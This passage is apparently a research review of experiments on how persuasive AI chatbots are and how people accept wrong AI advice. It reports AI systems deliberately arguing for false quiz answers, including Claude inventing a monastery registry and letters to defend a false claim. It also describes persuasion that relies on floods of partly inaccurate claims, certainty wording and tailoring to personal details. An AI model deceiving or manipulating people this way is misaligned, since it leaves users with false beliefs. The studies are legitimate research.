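A rough calculation illustrates how little time the listener would have for each claim. The median persuasive conversation in their first three experiments had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. If the AI wrote six replies of 294 words, reading all 1,764 words at 240 words a minute would take about 7 minutes 20 seconds. The remaining 6 minutes 40 seconds would leave about 11 seconds for each of 37 claims, including any time spent typing. With the capped AI, reading six replies would take less than a minute and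 a half, leaving about a minute for each of 12 claims, though most of that minute would be spent waiting for the next reply. These medians cover conversations with humans as well as with AI, so the real figures for either kind of AI could differ quite a bit.

Eleven seconds may be enough to notice that a claim sounds odd, but it is rarely enough to look it up. Listeners don't have to check every claim if the conclusion depends on a single step, as in the argument that the steel did not melt and so could not have failed. They can spend all their time on that step, but picking it out from the other 36 claims takes some knowledge of the subject. Consistent with this, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But people who know less also have more to learn from accurate information, so the difference doesn't show that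 they checked the claims less well.

People also write little in reply. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants typed a median of 68 words per conversation, or about ten per turn, while the chatbots produced a median of 614 words in the first experiment and 757 in the second. Participants may have had objections they didn't type, but the AI couldn't answer those, so they never saw whether it had a good answer.

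Overload can't fully explain AI's persuasiveness. In the *Science* study, reading a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. A message that takes less than a minute to read and requires no reply therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026 that they had not preregistered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked the participants the same questions again, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Under the elaboration likelihood model, attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments, so we would expect a steep decline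 if the AI had left people little time to think. But the human persuaders wrote slowly and made few claims, and their effects also faded substantially. Forgetting, or hearing the other side later, could explain both declines.

### More persuasive and less accurate

In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, changes that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The researchers used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and it rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84).

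| Change to the AI | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) told to supply information | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other instructions |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points higher | About 13 points lower |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
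| Training on successful past conversations (open models) | No clear change | 4.9 points higher |

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such an AI would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. In the average condition, the AI made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

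The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, its accuracy fell by 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors more likely appear because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state reliably. Listeners are still exposed to more errors, which can leave them with false beliefs about the facts.

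People in the 2026 experiments showed little sign of noticing inaccurate claims. The number of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to how much people felt lied to (r = 0.05). Someone could notice a mistake without suspecting dishonesty, but a listener who caught many errors would probably have become more suspicious. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89), as one would expect if false claims persuade people about as well as true ones. The gap between the two figures is weak evidence, though, because there were so few groups to compare and the two counts rose and fell together.

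### A live quiz with right answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the taker chose the answer they were arguing for. The takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that its advice might not help. They were not allowed to search the web.

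Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others offered a made-up alternative, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or *The Ballet of the Swan*, and a third set asked for short-term forecasts. A follow-up study used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The trivia and made-up-alternative questions appeared in both studies, and on these the takers followed their persuaders as follows:

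| Persuader | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 40.0% | 54.0 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | 91.9% | 34.7% | 57.2 points |
| Humans | 89.8% | 28.2% | 61.5 points |

Participants rejected Claude's wrong answers more often than they accepted them. But they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with either AI than with a human, because the AIs' advantage over human persuaders was larger when arguing for wrong answers. This is partly because human persuaders already succeeded about 90% of the time when arguing for right answers, which left the AIs little room to do better. Claude's advantage was statistically clear for both right and wrong answers, while DeepSeek's was clear only for wrong ones. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker because its human persuaders came from the earlier study. The measure of how well people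 told right answers from wrong ones also includes prior knowledge, since someone who knows that Munch painted *The Scream* will agree with an honest persuader and reject a misleading one without weighing what either of them writes.

On the full set of questions in the first study, people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. With Claude arguing for the right answer they got 82.4%, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one they got 55.1%. Claude was equally likely to argue for either, so their overall accuracy was roughly the average of the two, 68.8%. The same average for human persuaders is 70.2%, equal to the score of people working alone. For DeepSeek it is 70.7%, compared with 75.3% for people answering that study's questions alone. So when an AI was as likely to defend a false answer as a true one, listening to it did not improve people's accuracy on average, and listening to DeepSeek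 appears to have lowered it by several points.

The example conversations show how an AI could keep defending a false answer. One quiz question was whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. Claude argued that it was, saying that documents from his early years in a monastery listed him as Luther Martin. When the quiz taker asked which documents, Claude cited a registry at the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt and some early letters. Asking for a source is a sensible way to test a claim, but here Claude responded with more false detail, and the quiz taker could not look anything up.

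The AIs' influence weakened as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by roughly a point with each question after that. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank at a similar rate. Human persuaders' influence did not decline. The AIs' decline came almost entirely from questions on which they argued for the wrong answer. People followed Claude's wrong advice about 1.6 points less often with each question, while their acceptance of its right answers barely changed. Over ten questions, people became about 10 points better at telling right advice from wrong.

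Liu and colleagues found a likely reason in an unplanned analysis. Some people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, which suggests that they had caught it being wrong. After this happened, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Catching a human persuader in the same way made no difference. Following a persuader less often after catching it being wrong is how epistemic vigilance should work, but it depends on the listener already knowing some of the answers. People would also have fewer chances to catch a persuader that was usually right.

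### Volume or confidence

Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason for AI's advantage, which is its use of words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally". Claude used these words more often than humans did, and people more often followed persuaders who used them. Among several text features tested together, only these words significantly explained part of Claude's advantage. Humans used more hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", but using fewer hedges did not predict success. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, by contrast, find that little of the gap between humans and AI remains after accounting for the number of claims.

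Claude's advantage in the quiz may be partly or wholly due to how much it wrote, which was about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders. In the combined analysis, certainty words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's advantage of nearly 8 points, and the number of words for about 4.8. But the estimate for the number of words is so imprecise that the true contribution could be zero or the entire advantage. The measure of certainty is also crude, because it counts only eight words and omits "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the published conversations. DeepSeek also used the listed words more often than Claude but was less persuasive.

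In political conversations, the cap's effect is some evidence against confidence as the main explanation. The cap eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, even though a model that has to be brief presumably sounds about as sure of itself as before. Chen and colleagues, however, found that conversations in which the AI admitted uncertainty or trade-offs moved people less, although an AI may make such concessions mostly to people who are resisting it. Confidence may also matter more for quiz questions than for policies. A quiz question often depends on a single fact, so a persuader who has stated it has little to add except confidence, whereas a policy such as raising the pension age has many considerations for and against it. None of these studies randomly varied how confident the AI sounded while keeping its claims the same.

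## Experiments on arguing back

In the political experiments, people could object to anything the chatbot wrote, but they typed only about ten words per turn. Some may have had no objections, some may have had too little time to type them, and others may have seen no point in arguing with a machine.

### Arguing less with a supposed AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarises experiments that Tomaino and Jung ran on this last possibility. People chatted about a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote every reply, with instructions to argue against the person's initial view.

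People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less. Their messages contained less open disagreement, fewer negations, fewer words such as "but" and "however", and fewer reasons for their own position. They also moved further towards the other side. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they make the effort only with a partner who seems persuadable. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable, and many explained that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. They may be partly right, since MIT Sloan describes consultants who found that a model defended its answer harder the more they challenged it.

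If people hold back because arguing seems pointless, giving them a reason to argue should shrink the AI's advantage. It did shrink when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded or asked them to try to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they could not answer. These results are better evidence than a correlation between arguing and resisting, because the researchers changed people's reasons for arguing. But hearing that an AI can be persuaded might also make it seem less of an authority, which would weaken its influence in another way. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much of AI's persuasiveness they could explain.

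Tomaino also thinks arguing protects people by leading them to come up with more reasons for what they already believe, whereas the students in Petty's distraction experiment resisted weak messages by finding fault with them. Coming up with more reasons works just as well for someone who is wrong. The experiments show that people became easier to persuade, but not that anyone misled them, because exercising in the evening isn't a mistake.

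### Conflicting results about the label

A similar experiment found that neither the chatbot's label nor its tone had a significant effect. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a belief that each had described. For 506 people this was a conspiracy theory, and for the rest it was another belief that most experts reject. The researchers introduced the chatbot as either an AI or an "expert", and gave it either a neutral or a more human tone. After two rounds, people's confidence had fallen by 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs.

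A Bayesian comparison favoured a model that ignored both label and tone by about 518,000 to 1, but part of that ratio is a penalty for complexity, because the other model had six extra terms. The label may also not have worked as intended, since participants could take an "expert" to be a machine. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

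The results of Boissin and Tomaino conflict less than they first appear to. Boissin and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people used the connecting words that mark an argument, whether they were told they were talking to an AI or an expert. If arguing back protects people from persuasion, a label that doesn't change how they argue shouldn't change how much they are persuaded. It is unclear why the label changed how people argued in Tomaino's study but not in Boissin's. One possible reason is that Tomaino compared an AI with an ordinary person, while Boissin compared it with an expert, who may seem just as unlikely to change their mind. The topic could matter too, because someone may defend a conspiracy theory they care about against any opponent but defend evening exercise only to someone friendly. Tone is a less likely explanation, since Boissin and colleagues varied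 it and it made no difference with either label.

A third experiment found the opposite of Tomaino's result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people, most of whom debated Claude Sonnet 4 about a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person. Confidence rose slightly in a control group that chatted about the fire service. The researchers had expected an AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, partly because of earlier work on how people receive opposing views from AI, which Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* also discusses.

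| Study | Topic | Supposed human | More persuasive label | Arguing back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion | Another participant | AI | Less with the AI label |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | "Expert" | No difference | No clear difference in connecting words |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human | No clear difference in self-reports |

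Ballot and colleagues asked people whether they had looked for flaws or found themselves disagreeing. These questions cover silent objections, which word counts miss, but they rely on people noticing and remembering them. The supposed human was more persuasive, but counterarguing did not clearly differ between the labels, so something else must have been involved. People rated the supposed human as more neutral, which statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in persuasion. They gave these ratings after the conversation, though, so being persuaded may have made their partner seem more neutral.

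The size of the gap is also uncertain. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which could have left the more trusting ones in that group. They suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since Boissin's study, especially about health. Together, these experiments show that people do not always let their guard down with an AI. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of 200 people conducted in Hebrew, also found that AI and human persuaders changed opinions to a similar degree.

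### When arguing back keeps people wrong

Arguing back improves people's judgment only if they do it more when the AI is wrong. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) describe a case where people argued more with an AI defending the consensus among economists. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which was told to correct the misconception and stay truthful.

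Before talking to the model, some people read a warning that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. People who saw this version wrote more and argued more, according to a language model that compared the transcripts in pairs. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 1.20 for people who saw no warning. Among those who strongly agreed with it at the start, 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% without the warning.

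The warning made people more combative and left them further from the experts' view. It also reduced their trust in AI, so it's hard to tell whether arguing kept people from giving up the misconception or they argued because they had already decided not to believe the model. The AI was always right in this test, so the results can't show whether the warning would have helped people reject false claims. Testing that would require a second version in which the AI defended the misconceptions.

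### Timed debates with GPT-4

People in these conversations could reply as briefly as they liked. For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead put 820 Americans into structured debates with either another person or GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned each debate a topic, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and each debater a side. Debaters had four minutes to present their arguments, three to rebut their opponent's, and three to conclude. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

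In some debates, one side received a few personal details about the other, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81.7% higher than in ordinary debates between humans. Without them, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters gained no clear benefit from the same information. GPT-4 seems to have used it to choose its arguments. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, GPT-4 presented a universal basic income to Republicans as a source of growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

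News reports often describe the result as 64%. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed*, for example, has personalised AI messages being "more persuasive 64% of the time" than messages from humans or from AI without personal data. The number is the odds ratio in another form:

1.817 / (1 + 1.817) ≈ 0.64

The 64% figure is roughly the chance that GPT-4 with personal details moves someone further than a human debater does, excluding ties. If 60 out of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would come out ahead in about 26 and the human in about 14. The figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of people's minds, and it doesn't compare GPT-4 with and without personal details. It is also imprecise, since the study's confidence interval for the odds translates to a range from 56% to 72%.

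If Tomaino is right that AI gains from people's reluctance to argue, making everyone write a rebuttal should reduce its advantage. GPT-4 had no clear lead without personal details, which is weak support for this because the study could have missed a modest lead. About 75% of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and PsyPost reports that people who thought they faced an AI changed their opinions more. But they guessed after the debate, so some may have decided their opponent was an AI because it had persuaded them.

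The topics made rebuttal fairly easy. Salvi and colleagues wanted all participants to be able to think of reasons for both sides quickly, so they left out questions that call for data or research, such as whether humans are the main cause of climate change. The debates therefore show little about how well people answer claims they would need to look up.

### Winning under formal rules

A change of opinion doesn't show who argued better. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well debaters argued separately from how persuasive they seemed. They built a debating platform, PERSUASIO, and used it to run 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups, which used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each working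 alone, as a team of agents, or as a team that could also look up past political arguments.

The platform follows rules for persuasive dialogue that Henry Prakken published in 2006. Each sentence counts as one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding a point or retracting one. The platform also keeps a public list of each debater's commitments. Suppose Ann opens by claiming that the state should cap rents, and Ben opens by denying it. When Ben asks why, Ann has to support her claim or retract it. She replies that rents have risen faster than wages, and the platform adds this to her commitments. Ben can concede that point and still argue that a cap would discourage building. Ann can concede that it would discourage some. She loses only if she withdraws her opening claim or accepts Ben's. If neither has lost after 30 minutes or 40 turns, the debate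 is a draw.

The researchers showed pairs of short debate excerpts to 3,234 crowd workers, who made 9,702 judgements about which speaker argued more persuasively. The nine AI set-ups took the top nine places. Individual judges often disagreed, but left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning judges produced very similar rankings overall. Under the formal rules, a student came first, and the paper's text counts six humans in the top ten, although its published ranking lists five.

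Robinson and colleagues conclude that AI's polished rhetoric doesn't reliably come with strong logic. The ranking supports a weaker version of this claim. Of the 22 debaters, 13 were human, so a random order would put about six humans in the top ten. Humans took all of the bottom eight places under the formal rules. On average, the AI set-ups placed fifth with the crowd and eighth under the rules, while the students placed 16th and 14th, so the AI set-ups still led under the rules, but by less. Some individual places changed much more. The GPT-4o team with access to past arguments came first with the crowd but 13th under the rules, and the student who won under the rules had come 15th with the crowd.

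The rules also probably don't measure logic. A debater wins when the opponent concedes, and nothing in the procedure checks whether the reasons support the conclusion. A debater who never concedes can't lose, however bad their arguments are. The AI debaters also decided for themselves whether they had conceded, so an overly agreeable model could lose even with the better case. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing the results with those of an independent judge.

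The evidence is also limited in other ways. Only 36 of the debates were between a human and an AI, and the second-placed set-up, Mistral Medium working alone, never debated a human. The researchers used a single topic and ran no significance tests. Some of the students had to defend left-wing or right-wing positions without knowing the difference between them. More skilled debaters might have done better, although coaching did little to make elite debaters more persuasive in live conversations.

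### What people write when they resist

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analyzed conversations with DebunkBot, the chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories among 2,190 people. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, they report that resistance was especially important among those most invested in a theory. Some of these people dismissed the chatbot as they might dismiss a naive person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another complained that it took anything in writing to be true.

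Such a reply answers any number of facts at once, which is useful against a chatbot that can produce dozens of them. It can also be reasonable, since a model that learned from published text could well repeat an official lie that nobody had exposed. But the objection applies equally to everything the chatbot writes, so it doesn't help anyone separate true claims from false ones. Wardle and colleagues offer these quotations as illustrations, so the quotations don't show how common this kind of resistance was.

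People can also dismiss an AI without arguing. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study in which 482 American adults made a choice in an imaginary dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI's response to their reasoning. Agreement made them more confident, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. They rated an AI that disagreed as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions. These people read only one response, and a real exchange may work differently. In Hruschka and Appel's *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (2026), 1,035 people's views became less polarised after live conversations with chatbots that opposed their most polarised political opinions.

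One large study suggests that people's replies to AI contain bad reasoning about as often as the AI's own messages. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. In the first three rounds of a conversation, the website offered ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" A program flagged logical fallacies in 17% of the people's messages and 14.5% of the models'. The models' fallacies were mostly of a few types, such as irrelevant points and false claims of cause and effect, while people's were more varied and included more emotional appeals and circular reasoning.

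The exact percentages mean little, because the researchers set the program's cut-offs themselves, and stricter ones would have flagged fewer messages on both sides. They also had another model translate the Italian into English first, which could have added or removed errors. Even the similarity between people and models is uncertain, because the program might spot fallacies more easily in blunt remarks than in polished paragraphs.

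Most participants stayed close to their original level of conviction over the four weeks. Those who trusted language models more also reported larger changes of opinion. Every participant talked to a model, so the study had no control group and can't show how much of this change the conversations caused.

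## Experiments on accepting wrong advice, confident wording and explanations

To find out how often people accept an AI's mistakes, researchers plant errors in its output and count how often people adopt them.

### Puzzles with a sabotaged assistant

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, because if its price is x dollars, the bat costs x + 1 and 2x + 1 = 1.10. Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Rejecting 10 cents takes only addition, which is easier than the algebra used to find the right answer. Unlike someone judging the argument about steel, a person checking an answer to this problem needs no outside facts.

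*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered studies that used seven reworded puzzles of this type, each with a tempting wrong answer. The studies covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each trial being one person's attempt at one puzzle. Most participants had a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that they could choose to consult. They could chat with it about any topic, as Shaw explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). But when they asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short rationale. On the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, the faulty version would have argued that the answer was 10 cents.

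In the first study, 359 people tried to solve puzzles in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of them. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a gain of 25 percentage points and a loss of 14 compared with having no chatbot (the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15). People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the trials. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer as their own 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or deliberation.

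The 79.8% figure doesn't mean that the chatbot caused all those errors. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the puzzles are designed so that most wrong answers are the tempting one. A rough calculation separates the errors the chatbot caused from those people would have made anyway. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the trials with a faulty chatbot, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, accuracy on the trials where they opened it must have fallen by

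14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

So out of every 100 times people asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it about 80 times, and about 27 of those were errors they would not otherwise have made. By the same reasoning, out of every 100 times they got a right answer, about 46 corrected someone who would otherwise have been wrong.

"Surrender" is also a claim about how people were thinking, which Shaw and Nave infer from the answers people gave. Someone who tried to check the chatbot's rationale but missed the flaw would count as having surrendered. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports some evidence that people make little effort. In two experiments, about 500 people worked on logic problems from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT, and most ChatGPT users rarely prompted it more than once per problem. But people can check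 an answer without asking a second question. Shaw and Nave also did not test how often people would follow the same wrong answers from a person or a textbook, so their results don't show that people defer to AI more than to other sources.

Access to the chatbot made people more confident. At the end of the first study, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it. Some of this increase was justified, because their average accuracy was about 51%, five percentage points higher than for people working alone. However, people who received faulty advice on more trials were not reliably less confident. In the third study, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, confidence was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong.

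### Deadlines, payment and feedback

The second and third studies tested whether circumstances change how often people follow the chatbot. These are the rates on trials where people opened the chat:

| Study and condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no deadline or payment per answer | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| 2: no deadline | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
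| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

In the second study, which involved 485 people, those with a deadline followed wrong answers about as often as those without one. Digital Today's report that time pressure strengthened people's tendency to accept wrong answers can therefore be misleading. People with a deadline followed right answers less often, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the deadline had a different effect on following right answers than on following wrong ones. On a puzzle that people attempted without the chatbot, the deadline reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%, partly because the researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

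The idea that time pressure increased surrender probably comes from an analysis that pooled all three studies. In that analysis, people who asked for help and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7.1% of the time. With a deadline, the share who rejected it and solved the puzzle fell to 6.2%, and the share who rejected it and failed rose to 13.8%. These shares imply that people with a deadline followed 80% of wrong answers, more than the 72.3% in the second study, possibly because the two analyses treat unanswered puzzles differently. Shaw and Nave's test compares following only with successful rejection, so surrender appears to rise partly because people who distrusted the chatbot had too little time to find the right answer themselves.

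News reports cite different headline figures from this research. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives 80%, the result of the first study. Digital Today gives the pooled figure of 73.2% but describes it as a share of users, when it is a share of the trials on which someone consulted a faulty chatbot.

In the third study, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they requested from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not become suspicious of everything it wrote.

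But payment and feedback also improved people's unaided performance, from 42.4% to 64.2%. With a faulty chatbot, the paid group solved 45.5% of the puzzles, 19 points fewer than alone, and the unpaid group solved 30.7%, 12 points fewer. The difference between those two losses could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm relative to unaided performance. Across all trials with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong, the paid group scored 63.3%, about the same as without it.

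This study can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because one group received both. Feedback could have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes and that the obvious answers to these puzzles were often wrong, while payment gave them a reason to check.

In the first study, people who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. The study didn't vary people's trust, so this doesn't prove that lowering it would help.

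### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people answered correctly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) instead studied whether people declined to answer, using five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose details that few texts mention so that the model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always give a wrong answer.

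In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask the AI. A replication with prerecorded answers found 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the second and third experiments, people could choose whether to ask the AI, while in the fourth its answer appeared automatically.

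| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. They were also much more confident. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

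With these stakes, answering earns money on average only if someone has more than a 50% chance of being right. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of all questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

In the third experiment, people asked the AI for help on an average of 4.53 questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't, and they got more questions right when it was. They received no feedback, so a financial reason to be careful can reduce reliance on AI even without feedback. But the stakes restored only a small part of people's willingness to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but found no reliable difference.

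These experiments show how people respond to a bad answer, not how often current chatbots give one. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

### When correcting takes effort

Many people review AI output as part of their job, and rejecting it often creates extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,784 crowd workers who checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table of emissions and a suggestion such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," which the workers had to mark correct or incorrect. The researchers, not an AI, wrote the suggestions and based the errors on ones that language models had made on the same task.

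Half of the workers only had to mark wrong suggestions, while the others also had to enter the right value. As expected, workers who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for other factors. So the extra effort made people more willing to accept suggestions in general. The harm would depend on which mistakes matter more. In medical screening, for instance, accepting a wrong all-clear could be much worse than questioning a right one.

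The kind of error mattered much more than the extra effort. Workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. One correct suggestion, for BlackBerry, also depended on a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it. The workers had the instructions on screen and no deadline, but many apparently didn't understand the rules well enough to apply them.

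Workers with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate, which Beck and colleagues present as evidence that sceptics are better at detecting errors. But four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted everything. The sceptics caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, their tendency to reject suggestions could have made them less accurate.

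A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers did not clearly improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small and most people had little chance of winning it. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong also had no clear effect. In the live quiz by Liu and colleagues, people became warier of an AI after apparently catching it in an error. Beck's workers received no feedback, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to become warier.

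### Confident wording

These experiments show that people accept wrong AI output, but not what makes it convincing. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw points to AI's confident manner and the few signs of doubt in its answers. But the faulty chatbot always gave its wrong answers confidently, so the studies can't show how often people would have followed hedged ones. People can also accept wrong output without confident prose, as Beck's workers did with many wrong suggestions that were just a single number attributed to an AI.

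Steyvers and colleagues (2025) varied the wording directly in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. They compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to each answer. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old models now. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did.

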